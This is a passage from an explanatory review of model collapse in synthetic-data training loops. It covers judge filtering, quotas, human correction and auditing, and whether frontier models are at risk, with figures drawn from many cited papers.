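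The selector's preferences may also change in practice. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. When users initially wanted only aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds without real photographs. With 90% real photographs, the classes stayed close to even. Their theorem guarantees a single stable outcome if the synthetic share is small enough, but with this experiment's settings that share must be below about one in ten billion, so the theorem doesn't cover the run with 90% real photographs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data isn't enough to correct for deliberate manipulation of the selection.

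### Selecting for quality and variety together

A developer can also select for variety directly. Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, had a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters write 300,000 new maths problems based on 7,500 existing ones. A 9-billion-parameter model attempted each problem 16 times, and the researchers dropped problems that it solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Among the rest, they defined quality as difficulty, so a problem solved in 20% of attempts scored 0.8. (This is not a judge's opinion, though a language model did label the skills each problem needed, and the researchers used those labels to measure variety.)

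They then trained the smaller model on selections of 4,096 to 32,768 problems. On MATH, the benchmark that the original problems came from, selecting for quality helped more than selecting for variety. Variety helped more on AIME, a harder competition used as the unfamiliar test. With 96 attempts per AIME problem, the model trained on the most varied selection solved 25% of the problems, compared with 19% for a random selection. This advantage became clear only from about 16 attempts. Selecting for both quality and variety worked best on both tests at nearly all sample sizes. The model trained on 32,768 problems chosen this way scored 45.5% on MATH, close to the 47% they reached with 500,000 training examples.

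The same quality score did harm when the researchers used it during generation. In one version, they used high-scoring problems as examples for generating new ones, and the student model did worse than with problems based only on the original 7,500. Difficult problems were more likely to contain an error in the intended solution, so this procedure probably produced more faulty problems. Developers who put a judge's highest-scoring problems back into the prompts could get the same result.

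*SPARQ* is also one of the few papers to measure variety before and after filtering. The quality filter cut the number of different skill combinations from about 4,250 to 2,000 with the simplest generation method, and from 5,000 to 3,000 with the one designed for variety. Part of the loss is due to the smaller dataset, since the filter removed at least half of the problems.

Hardly any papers measure how filtering by judges changes the variety of the data. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which describes training data for AI agents that delegate work, is typical in that it reports the spread of topics only for the 2,871 of 4,413 examples that its judge accepted. A developer can fill this gap by using several measures of variety to compare the accepted texts with an equally large random sample of the unfiltered texts.

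### A low bar instead of the top ranks

The simplest way to limit the loss of variety is to use the judge only to remove bad text. Suppose two styles start out equally common and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, but the favoured style's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. Rejecting the lowest-scoring 13% or so of the texts keeps 90% of the favoured style and 84% of the other. After five rounds at these rates, the favoured style makes up 59% of the texts. If only the top 9% are kept each round, 11.5% of the favoured style and 6.7% of the other survive, and the favoured style's share reaches 94% after five rounds.

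Ferbach and colleagues' theory supports this, because texts above a simple pass mark all count as ties. In one experiment, they capped the reward near its maximum so that the model would settle on a region instead of a single point. A low pass mark doesn't make the judge's preferences harmless, though. Like the inaccurate verifier that Yi and colleagues studied, a more lenient judge may bring the model to the same end point as a stricter one, only more slowly.

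### Quotas

With a quota, the developer fixes each topic's or style's share in advance and uses the judge to select texts within each group. In the two-style example, the developer would generate 1,250 texts in the favoured style and 1,667 in the other to get 1,000 accepted texts in each, and the split would stay even in every round.

Wei and colleagues tested a related idea by putting the quota into the real data. They wanted four of the ten image classes to keep a share of at least 8% each. With equal parts of synthetic images and evenly mixed photographs, all four fell below 8%. Choosing the photographs to protect these classes kept all four above 8%, even though photographs made up only a third of the training data. This cost about 7% more than the even mix that failed, and a third less than an even mix with enough photographs to succeed.

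However, meeting the target at the lowest cost required taking about 97% of the photographs from the four protected classes, which left almost none for cats or dogs. Quotas protect only the groups the developer has thought to list. Within a group, the judge can still favour one kind of text, so the judge's threshold should stay low there too.

### Judges with different tastes

Having several judges vote reduces random errors only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ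 are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth 4.8.

Agreement between model judges is weak evidence that a filter is sound, because judges with the same bias would also agree. *From Procedures to Permissions* reports that its judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 91% of 100 randomly chosen examples, and concludes that the choice of judge matters little. That may be true, but the comparison included no human verdicts, and GLM-5.2 had also generated the examples.

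A developer can preserve variety by letting judges with different criteria take turns instead of voting. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) prove that this can maintain several kinds of output without any human data. They tested it on CIFAR-10 by choosing at random which class to reward in each selection. The table converts their entropy figures into the number of equally common classes that would give the same entropy.

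| Preferences taking turns | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, used 70% and 30% of the time | 1.0 |
| Two, used equally | 3.0 |
| Four, used equally | 5.3 |
| Five, used equally | 5.4 |

A minority preference given 30% of the turns made almost no difference. The preferences also have to differ enough. In a simpler simulation, two similar preferences led the model to a narrow compromise between them. Three judges that all reward tidy explanations would probably have the same effect, even if different companies made them. Giving judges different instructions, such as one prompt that rewards accuracy and another that rewards a natural voice, may matter more than using different models. Averaging the judges' scores would remove the benefit of using several judges, because the average acts as a single reward.

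### Duplicates and rejected samples

Removing near-duplicates limits how many copies of an overused pattern reach the student. It makes sense to do this after scoring, because if the developer first keeps only one of five similar texts and the judge then rejects it, the idea is lost even if another version would have passed. Choosing at random among the versions that pass is safer than keeping the highest-scoring one, which would again select for the judge's preferences.

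The evidence for the benefit is unclear. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) cut 78,000 synthetic instructions to 26,000 by removing texts with similar meanings, and reports a significant gain in diversity. But the average distance between texts fell from 0.380 to 0.349, which would normally mean less variety. Either the measure is mislabelled or the remaining texts were closer together on average. Neither removing duplicates nor filtering can add anything new, as Bashir and colleagues note about their own reviewer model, so missing topics have to come from better prompts or sources.

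An audit of rejected samples can show which kinds of text the judge rejects too often. The developer mixes a few hundred rejected texts with accepted ones, hides the verdicts and asks people which texts they would keep. If they would keep 15 of 50 rejected dialogues but only 3 of 50 rejected articles, the judge is probably too strict with dialogue, and the developer can change the judge's instructions or lower the passing score for dialogues. Rejections based on taste deserve the closest look. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, the judge marked 385 examples as unnatural or too aware of the exercise and 895 as incorrect or incomplete. A second reader could more easily dispute the 385 verdicts about style.

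## Human correction during repeated retraining

People who review text that a judge rejected can recover good examples, but only from what the model has already written. They can contribute more if they also write new text and label and correct examples, and a developer can involve them at several points in each round of retraining.

| What people do | What they add that the model lacks |
|---|---|
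| Write seed examples | Subjects and answers the model would rarely generate |
| Label examples the model gets wrong | Correct answers it can't find itself |
| Edit outputs before training | The exact place where a nearly correct answer goes wrong |
| Audit a random sample | An error rate that doesn't depend on the model's confidence |
| Stop or reverse a round | A decision about which losses matter |

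Writing seed examples takes little labour because the model generates many more from them, but it also multiplies their mistakes. *Interdisciplinary Development and Fine-Tuning of CARDIO, a Large Language Model* describes how two experts tried to limit such mistakes in a model that teaches people with HIV about heart health. Each expert wrote half of a set of question-and-answer pairs and revised the other's half. After training partly on these, the model wrote new pairs, which both experts reviewed independently.

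### Labels for the examples the model fails

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, prove that even a poor source of outside answers can keep a model improving. Each round of their procedure works as follows:

1. The model writes k answers to every prompt in a fixed set.
2. A quality check finds the correct answers, which join the training data.
3. Prompts without a correct answer go to an outside labeller, who answers each one once.
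4. All the labeller's answers join the training data unchecked, with a small combined weight w.
5. The next model trains on everything collected so far.

Suppose the model fails 1,000 prompts and the labeller gets only 10% of them right. Nobody knows which 100 answers are correct, but the next model gives each of those answers with a probability of at least 10%. With enough attempts, it produces the correct answer, which passes the quality check. That answer is then added to the training data in every later round and outweighs the earlier wrong answers. The number of failed prompts falls to 900, then 810, and drops below 100 after 22 rounds. Amin and colleagues compare this to boosting, a method that builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones by focusing on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

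If β is the share of prompts the labeller answers correctly, ε the acceptable error and P the number of prompts, the theorem requires

rounds T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2w/(βε) + 1

attempts k ≥ (2 ln T + ln P)/β

With 7,000 prompts, a target of 95% correct and w = 0.05, a labeller who is right 10% of the time needs 58 rounds and 170 attempts per prompt, while one who is right half the time needs 13 rounds and 28 attempts per prompt. The guarantee holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1/T.

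The proof assumes that the quality check never makes a mistake and that the model fits its training data perfectly, however little weight an example has. It covers only the prompts in the set, not new ones. The most demanding condition is that β stays above a fixed level in every round, even though the remaining prompts get harder. If experts solve 40% of the failed prompts in the first round, 20% of the rest in the second, 10% in the third and so on, about 39% of the original failed prompts never get a correct answer.

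Amin and colleagues recognise this problem but argue that people's success rate need not collapse, because a better model gives them better drafts to repair. This is plausible, but their experiments can't confirm it because no people took part. The labeller was a copy of Gemma 2 2B, the same base model they were training. It had a fixed number of attempts per round, so each problem got more attempts as fewer remained. In the main version, the researchers used the known solutions to pick out the labeller's correct answers, and passed on a wrong answer only if the labeller had found no correct one.

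Training ran for five rounds on 7,000 school maths problems from GSM8K and, separately, on 374 Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. The scores are for new problems.

| Training data | Maths | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Model's own answers, unfiltered | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Model's own correct answers | 37.1% | 32.0% |
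| The same, plus labels for random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| The same, plus labels for failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |

In maths, outside labels for random problems added 4.9 points, and targeting the labels at failures added another 2.6. In Python, targeting made no clear difference. Targeting helped more on the training problems themselves, which are what the theory covers. These results therefore support using outside labels more strongly than they support targeting them.

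*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to target labels. After fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved at some skills it already had, such as problems about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra.

Unlike Amin and colleagues, they avoid labeling the very hardest problems. Their program has the model answer each candidate problem several times, measures how much the plausible answers differ in meaning, and selects problems with a moderate amount of disagreement. They reason that problems with unanimous answers teach little, while wide disagreement suggests a problem is beyond the model's reach. Qwen-3-4B averaged 71.1% on four reasoning tests before either kind of training, 71.9% after training on human data, and 72.9% after training on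 data chosen this way.

A strong model supplied the labels in this experiment, but a developer could use the same method to choose what human experts label. Its serious weakness is that it misses confident errors, because a model that is confidently wrong also gives unanimous answers, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Experts may have most to add on these errors, so some of the labelling budget should go to randomly chosen unanimous answers.

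### Editing outputs before they become training data

A person or program can repair a flawed output instead of discarding it. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) analyzed how such corrections affect repeated retraining when the original human data is kept and corrected synthetic data is added each round. Their ideal correction mixes the model's output distribution with that of the best model the developer could train, in the proportion 1 to γ. At γ = 0 the model's distribution is unchanged, and at γ = 1 the two distributions have equal weight.

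In the bound, the error carried from one round to the next is multiplied by ρ/(1 + γ), where ρ depends on the amount of synthetic data. If ρ = 0.8, then without correction (γ = 0) the error added in each round can build up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times its size. At γ = 1 the factor is 0.4, and the error can build up to about 1.7 times its size. Strong correction also lets the developer add up to twice as much synthetic data under the same guarantee, or roughly one generated example for each real one instead of one for every two.

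An ideal corrector would already have to know the right distribution, so the experiments use substitutes. In the main experiment, a model generated human movements from written descriptions, and a physics simulator replaced each movement with the closest one that a body could perform. Each round used 64 real movements and 64 generated ones. Without correction, quality and variety deteriorated over 50 rounds. Correction removed this harm, but the results were only about as good as with the real movements alone, so the synthetic data brought little benefit.

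A second experiment shows that correction can make training data less varied. The researchers replaced each generated image of a handwritten digit with the nearest of 16 average images of that digit, which limited the synthetic part of the training data to at most 160 different pictures. The model still produced legible digits after 50 rounds, and the 12,000 real images presumably preserved the variety. A human editor who rewrites every answer in the same house style could do similar damage, so editors should fix only the errors.

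Gillman and colleagues considered manual correction impractical for large datasets, and some later work automates it. Zhu and colleagues, for example, change individual tokens in existing text. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, this token-level editing did about as well as human data.

Expert correction can still work well in a narrow field. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, trained a parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on and labels its grammatical role. The texts were 160 inventories from medieval Marseille, in Latin mixed with Occitan. In each of nine rounds, the current model annotated about 200 sentences, an expert corrected them, and the next model learned from the corrections. The share of words with the right link and label rose from 48% to 92%, compared with 62% for the best existing Latin model.

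Correcting 1,804 sentences took 33 hours, or about 66 seconds each. The inventories are unusually repetitive, with ten grammatical patterns covering 44% of the sentences, so the model learned a lot from each correction. The project shows how much time correction takes and how much it helps, but it doesn't test whether correction prevents model collapse, because a parser doesn't write its own training texts.

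At the same speed, correcting 100,000 outputs would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a full-time working year, so a developer will usually have to choose which outputs people review. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a critic model checks labels and sends suspicious ones to people. Ideally, the share sent to people equals the labelling model's error rate, so 15% if it labels 85% correctly. In practice that wasn't quite enough, because the critic misses some errors. Adding a 10% buffer nearly closed the remaining performance gap on four of six datasets.

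### Auditing a random sample

When a model chooses which outputs people review, nobody reads the ones it rates as safe, whereas a random sample of the whole batch would include some of them. Suppose a batch contains 100,000 items, and reviewers find 20 errors in a random sample of 400. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 7.5%, so the batch probably contains between 3,000 and 7,500 errors. The developer should set the highest acceptable error rate before seeing the sample's results.

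| Highest acceptable error rate | Decision |
|---|---|
| 8% | Admit the batch, because the whole interval is below the limit |
| 6% | Postpone the decision and check more items |
| 2% | Reject or repair the batch, because the whole interval is above the limit |

Correcting the 20 errors does almost nothing for the batch, since about 4,980 would remain.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items. If reviewers found 80 errors in 1,600 items, the interval would be about 4% to 6.2%, which still doesn't quite settle the 6% case. Dividing the batch into groups beforehand may work better. Say 40 of the original 400 items are hard problems and contain 10 of the 20 errors. Their error rate is 25%, with an interval of about 14% to 40%. The other 360 items have an error rate of 2.8%, with an interval of about 1.5% to 5%. The developer can now admit the ordinary items and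 send the hard ones to experts. (Setting these groups after seeing the errors would make the intervals unreliable.)

### Stopping and rolling back

A batch can pass its audit and still make the next model worse, so people also need to compare the models from successive rounds. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a system that learns which of its own parts to update with new information. In one version, accuracy rose only slightly between the second and fourth rounds, from 35.4% to 36.5%, while the number of distinct choices per 100 fell from 82 to 5. In another, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 6.7% in a single round, while the number of distinct choices stayed at 99. A developer who tracked only one of these measures would have missed one of the failures. The researchers treat the second round as an early stopping point.

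Someone has to decide whether a loss of variety matters, since it may be harmless in a model that converts dates but ruinous in one that writes dialogue. A rollback has to restore the data pool as well as the weights, or the next model will still train on the suspect batch. Xie and Hu recommend keeping one human-trained model frozen when several models learn from one another. This also gives the developer a fixed point of comparison.

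### What reviewers miss

The interval in the audit example accounts only for random sampling error. If reviewers notice 80% of errors, the 20 they found imply 25 in the sample, and the interval becomes roughly 4% to 9.5%. Its upper end would then exceed the 8% limit, so the developer could no longer admit the batch. To estimate how many errors reviewers miss, the developer can plant known errors in the sample. These should be as fluent as the model's own mistakes, since a reviewer who spots every typo may still accept a false date.

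Mistakes in fluent text are a particular danger in repeated retraining. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, describe a stage in which factual accuracy deteriorates but the prose stays fluent. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem in medical records. Without human verification, rare but critical findings such as collapsed lungs vanished from the generated content, and the rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%. Physicians who didn't know where the documents came from judged the generated ones useless after two rounds of retraining. This suggests that expert review can catch the problem, though a doctor approving drafts between appointments may be less careful than one taking part in a study.

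Reviewers who see a draft first may also anchor on it and accept an answer they wouldn't have given themselves. Pizzorno proposes using the share of words the expert corrects as a signal for when to stop. That share fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%, then levelled off. But it would also fall if an expert grew used to the model's habits and stopped objecting. A developer can check for this by having reviewers answer some items before they see the draft, then comparing their corrections on those items with their corrections on similar items where they saw the draft first.

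Simple agreement between reviewers is not very informative when errors are rare. If two people each flag 20 of 400 items at random, they agree on about 90% of the items but on average have only one flagged item in common. Looking at the flagged items and having a third expert settle the disputes is more useful. For larger sets of labels, *REALM* (2026) tests a method that accounts for each annotator's expertise during fine-tuning. The method kept its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the same noisy labels even with five to ten times as much training.

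Human reviewers act as verifiers, and over many rounds a model can drift towards their errors, as it can towards those of a verification program. A developer can test whether the reviewers' choices help by running a second training loop that discards the same number of outputs at random. *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025) includes this control, though for a quality filter that may not have involved people. After five rounds, the model's score for overlap with reference texts had risen by 6.6% with the filter and fallen by 4.2% with random removal.

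On the hardest problems, experts may not know the answer. Reviewers should be able to mark an item "can't judge", and the developer should count these items separately in the audit. If 30 of the 400 items were marked this way and all were wrong, the sample would contain 50 errors instead of 20, an error rate of 12.5%. Leaving such items out of the training data is safer than counting them as correct, unless a better expert or a formal check can settle them.

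## Whether model collapse threatens frontier models today

Most of the loops described so far used small models, and many left out safeguards that large developers apply routinely. Researchers disagree about whether collapse also threatens frontier models, the most capable models of their time, partly because they define "collapse" differently.

### Eight meanings of collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Many of the papers never state which one they use, and some switch between several. Judging by the last column, collapse would be much easier to notice in a frontier model under some definitions than under others.

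| Meaning | What happens | How it would show in a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss | Error on real data rises fast and steeply | Ordinary benchmarks would fall |
| Any loss | Error is higher than with real data alone | Only a comparison model could reveal it |
| Unlimited loss | Error keeps growing from round to round | Successive releases would get worse |
| Vanishing variety | Output narrows towards a single point | Obvious late on, but early on only in large samples |
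| Changed scaling | Extra data helps less than it should | The developer could see it in its own loss curves |
| Lost or blended categories | Whole kinds of content vanish or merge | Tests on that kind of content would fall |
| Lost rare content | Uncommon facts, words and styles vanish | Only tests of rare content would fall |
| Invented content | Output includes things the real data never would | Hard to tell from ordinary false statements |

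Alemohammad's and Gerstgrasser's teams disagreed about whether an image experiment showed model collapse. The error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. Alemohammad's team counted any rise in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser's counted only unlimited growth.

Different kinds of damage can also occur together without one causing the other. When a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its spread shrinks to nothing and its average distance from the truth grows without limit. *Position* shows that the distance grows because the curve's centre wanders at random, not because rare values are lost.

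*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to relying on averages. Researchers can average the error over thousands of simulated loops, but a developer trains only one series of models. The paper therefore defines a single series as collapsing if, after enough rounds, the model almost certainly ends up at least some fixed distance from the truth. The objection is also fair for the web, which has only one history.

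### What developers disclose

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally don't publish token counts for their training data, so the best evidence comes from open models. *K2-Horizon* describes its data pipelines in detail but remarks that open releases rarely do so. The table compares three models already mentioned, including the one in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, with Mellum2, from the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

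| Model | Pretraining tokens | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (four of six models) | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion tokens |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion, sampled from a mix of 20 trillion | Over 8 trillion tokens generated: about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code |
| German–English model | About 23 trillion in the first phase, counting repeats | Rephrased, translated and question-and-answer text from Nvidia's collection |
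| Mellum2 | About 10.6 trillion | Code rewriting, code review, explanations and other code tasks |

If all the text that DatologyAI generated for Trinity Large went into the 20-trillion-token mix once, the synthetic share α was about 0.4, close to K2-Horizon's 0.45. These shares are far higher than a developer would pick up by accident from a web crawl.

Nvidia has also expanded its synthetic web text. It used to rephrase only the best pages, but according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it has now used a Qwen model to rephrase the next tier too, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens from 110 crawls between 2013 and 2025. Some pages in the latest crawls were presumably already model-generated, so part of this text has passed through two models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 173 billion tokens of new GitHub code, collected up to September 2025, alongside several synthetic datasets. Adding one of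 these, a legal dataset, to the pretraining of the smaller Nano model raised its average score on legal questions from 64.6 to 74.7.

The later stages of training use less data, but the amounts are still large. K2-Horizon's flagship model was trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens in mid-training, including records of AI agents at work, and on 330 billion tokens in supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning.

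Developers rely heavily on quality scores to choose web text. K2-Horizon's team sorted 6.75 trillion tokens of web documents into five tiers, based on the highest score each document received from three classifiers. The team built training subsets from the top two tiers, which hold 28% of those tokens. Its human-written sources also include Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, court decisions, old books and scientific papers.

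The filters on synthetic text are looser. K2-Horizon's developers removed truncated texts, leaked formatting tokens and endless repetition, but they didn't check most of the mathematical answers or run the generated code. They argue that the model learns from each token separately, so discarding a solution because it contains "2 + 2 = 5" would waste thousands of useful tokens to remove one wrong one. This is reasonable if errors are scattered at random. But if the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the student will probably learn it, even if the surrounding tokens are correct.

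Even a well-resourced developer can find a filtering problem too late. While the Nano base model was in training, Nvidia noticed that its quality classifiers gave high scores to uninformative translated pages, such as adverts and everyday conversations. Nvidia then used another filter, based on a language model, to remove about 10.6% of the tokens from the published version of the dataset, which slightly improved benchmark scores in an internal test.

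### The case that the threat is contained

Schaeffer and colleagues judge each result by how closely its setup matches the way developers pretrain frontier models. They expect computing power, the amount of data and its quality to keep rising, and synthetic text to accumulate alongside human text. Under these conditions, they predict that the error on real data will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. Their main evidence comes from studies of accumulation, including work by Kazdan and colleagues, who describe the damage from training on fixed-size samples as slow and gradual. Schaeffer co-wrote those studies, so *Position* is not an independent review, though others have since proved similar results.

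Their standard also counts against some reassuring results. The stability proof by Bertrand and colleagues assumes that each model starts from the previous model's weights, and *Position* reports that no frontier model is known to have been trained this way. Zhu and colleagues' proof for token-level editing requires the number of edits to fall by a fixed proportion every round, but in their own GPT-2 experiment it fell only slightly.

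Another argument is about time. If each model simply copies the frequencies in D samples from the previous one, total collapse, with only one item left, takes a number of rounds proportional to

D × H

where H is the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. With text on the scale of the public web, this comes to trillions of models.

That calculation is a poor guide to the loss of rare content, which can start to disappear in the first round while common words survive for many rounds. But it also assumes that developers delete all their old data every round, which they don't.

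The most familiar argument against such a threat is that models have kept improving while generated text spread across the web, an observation that also prompted Turgeman and Tirer's work. In Amin and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 2B, a model from 2024, scored 21.9% on the GSM8K maths problems. The smallest K2-Horizon model has less than half as many parameters and scores 53.1% before post-training. The test conditions differ, and the newer model was trained on far more maths, much of it synthetic, but results like this are hard to reconcile with a severe general collapse.

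At small scale, even a wholly synthetic corpus can work. *It's All Training* describes a corpus generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it could answer questions without post-training. The same model trained on web text needed post-training to give any valid answers, and still scored at least ten points lower. This was a single round of generation from human-written articles, so it doesn't test what happens when successive models are each trained on the previous one's output.

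### What rising scores can hide

A model can improve every year and still be worse than it would have been without synthetic data. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. In the regression example, error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so this increase would cut it by 91%. If accumulated synthetic data then raised the error by 64%, the most the example allows, it would still be 85% lower than at the start, and the developer would see no sign of the loss.

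To measure how much quality a frontier model loses by training on generated text, someone would need a second frontier model, trained in the same way on the same amount of text but without any generated text. No such model is known to exist. Training one would be extremely expensive, and the developer would have to find trillions of tokens of recent human writing.

Standard benchmarks are also poor at detecting the loss of rare facts and variety, which are the more plausible kinds of damage. K2-Horizon's mid-training tests cover general knowledge, reasoning, maths, science, programming and following instructions, but none is designed to measure rare facts or variety. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions depend on rare facts. A model that forgot half of those facts would lose half a percentage point, less than the test's random error.

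Some damage may appear only after pretraining. *RePro* (2025), which trains a model to rephrase web pages faithfully, warns that a narrowed distribution harms post-training results even more than pretraining results. K2-Horizon's developers similarly hypothesize that a base model that can produce a wider range of text is better prepared for reinforcement learning, which can only reward what the model already writes occasionally.

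### The case for concern and the replies

Shumailov and colleagues warn that "indiscriminate use of model-generated content in training causes irreversible defects". Developers can reply that their use is not indiscriminate, but the more specific concerns of Shumailov's group, and of Dohmatob and colleagues, are harder to dismiss.

Dohmatob and colleagues write that collapse "cannot generally be mitigated by simple adjustments" as long as a share of the data remains synthetic. Larger models may also be vulnerable, since *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which more data or parameters made collapse worse.

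K2-Horizon's developers found that their maths data and their data in the style of fine-tuning examples helped small models quickly, but the benefit then levelled off, while web text became more valuable as models grew. The mix that was best for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was predicted to be the worst of three at 32 billion. A simple explanation is that more maths eventually stops helping with other subjects, although the result also resembles what Dohmatob and colleagues' more complex theory predicts. The team noticed the problem in advance and chose a mix with more web text. The predicted gap between the best and worst mixes was only about two points on the benchmark average.

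**Loss of rare content.** According to Shumailov and colleagues, rare events often matter to marginalised groups and are vital for understanding complex systems. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly agree. They expect some rare content and perhaps whole categories to disappear, but don't know how much, how fast, or how large a part synthetic data will play.

Developers can reply that they keep human text and base much of their synthetic text on it. K2-Horizon's team also found that its synthetic data compressed about as well as natural web text and code, which suggests that the data isn't unusually repetitive. But a compression test wouldn't reveal that every mention of a small village was missing. Quality filters may threaten such content more than model-generated text does. A filter could easily put a clumsy page by the village's only local historian in a low tier, and neither a detector nor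 a watermark would help prevent that.

Shumailov and colleagues see a "first mover advantage" for developers who collected their data before generated text spread. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that frontier developers already have that data, but this if anything supports the worry about everyone else. Newcomers can get old web text from Common Crawl's public archives, but they will find it harder to get recent writing, publishers' licences and conversations with users.

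Many smaller developers with weaker filters depend on a few large suppliers for training data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on an Nvidia dataset that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had helped generate. A fault in such a dataset can affect many models, but small developers also benefit when a supplier improves its data. A German–English model used a web dataset that Nvidia had filtered again before release, while Nvidia's Nano model had started training on the earlier version.

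Public filters don't catch everything. Zhang and colleagues searched two web crawls for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of nonsense text. They found 36, one of which had made it into FineWeb, a large open training corpus, whose language filter scored it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page among more than 443 million documents does no harm, but it shows that a filter can accept text that any reader would reject within a sentence. Chatbot prose is much harder to recognise than this kind of nonsense.

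Languages with little text online are a special case. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia translated English documents into 12 Indian languages and set aside 10% of a 100-billion-token training run for a mix of such text and natural text. Automatic checks covered every translation, and people reviewed only a sample. In separate tests, a 10% share already brought substantial gains. Synthetic data therefore helps in these languages, but a translated American page still covers American subjects, so local knowledge has to come from local writers.

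Together, these arguments make a sudden general failure of frontier models unlikely as long as developers keep their human data. They don't show how much rare knowledge is being lost, and nobody seems to be measuring it regularly.

### Tests that could settle the question

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) come closest to a direct test in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They trained separate 411-million-parameter models on each year of three web corpora, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. They measured how well each model predicted text from every other year, compared with a model trained on the same year as the text. Predictions got worse as the gap between training and test years grew, especially when the training text was older than the test text.

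An AI-text detector's scores were flat before ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards in the two corpora that extend past 2022. But documents had already been getting longer and easier to compress for years, and in 2017 Common Crawl expanded its coverage, which doubled the number of sites in one corpus and tripled it in the others. A model trained on 2024 text may therefore differ from one trained on 2019 text for many reasons besides AI-generated text. The same problem affects *Future of AI Models* (2025), which looks for contamination in the growing similarity of Wikipedia articles from one year's crawl to the next.

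Thomas and colleagues' models would allow a better comparison, although the study wasn't testing for collapse. The first comparison would be between a model trained on 2021 text and one trained on 2018 text, both tested on 2018 text. The second would be between a model trained on 2024 text and one trained on 2021 text, both tested on 2021 text. Both comparisons look back three years, avoid the change in 2017, and use test text from before ChatGPT. If the newer model falls further behind the older one in the second comparison than in the first, generated text is a plausible cause.

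A more conclusive experiment would change only the generated text. A developer could take a crawl from 2019, replace a quarter of its pages with model-written pages on the same subjects, and train one model on each version. Repeating the generation and training for more rounds would make the loop realistic. A third version, with different human pages in place of the model-written ones, would also be useful because new text of any kind can change a model. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), fine-tuning on posts from a forum for AI agents made models less factual and more misaligned, but an equal amount of text from Reddit had comparable effects.

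*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) further trains models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web text from after their original cut-off dates, which is close to what developers do in practice. To use this as a test for collapse, researchers would also have to train copies of the models on more text from before 2022 for comparison, because any further training can make a model forget things.

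Measuring whether models are losing rare knowledge requires a separate test set. Researchers could count how often facts occur in an archive from before 2022, group them by frequency, and have people write questions about each group. If collapse is removing rare content, successive models should get worse on the rarest group while holding steady on common facts. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of around 30%, a difference of less than about 4 points between two models tested separately could be due to chance. The questions should stay private, because developers already generate synthetic data to improve factual recall and could train on facts from a published test. Nobody appears to have tracked frontier models this way.

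Variety in model outputs is easier to measure. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 versions of the open Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, using four measures of variety. The same sequence of training methods reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data. The reduction was in the model's weights and didn't come from writing out its reasoning. The study covers stages of training within one model family, so it doesn't show whether each new generation is less varied than the last. Repeating it on several generations of base models would help to answer that.

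Such comparisons need more than one checkpoint per model, because a temporary drop in scores could be mistaken for model collapse. During mid-training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model lost about 28 points on a test of general knowledge and 15 on school maths, with no jump in its training loss. It had recovered by the next measurement.

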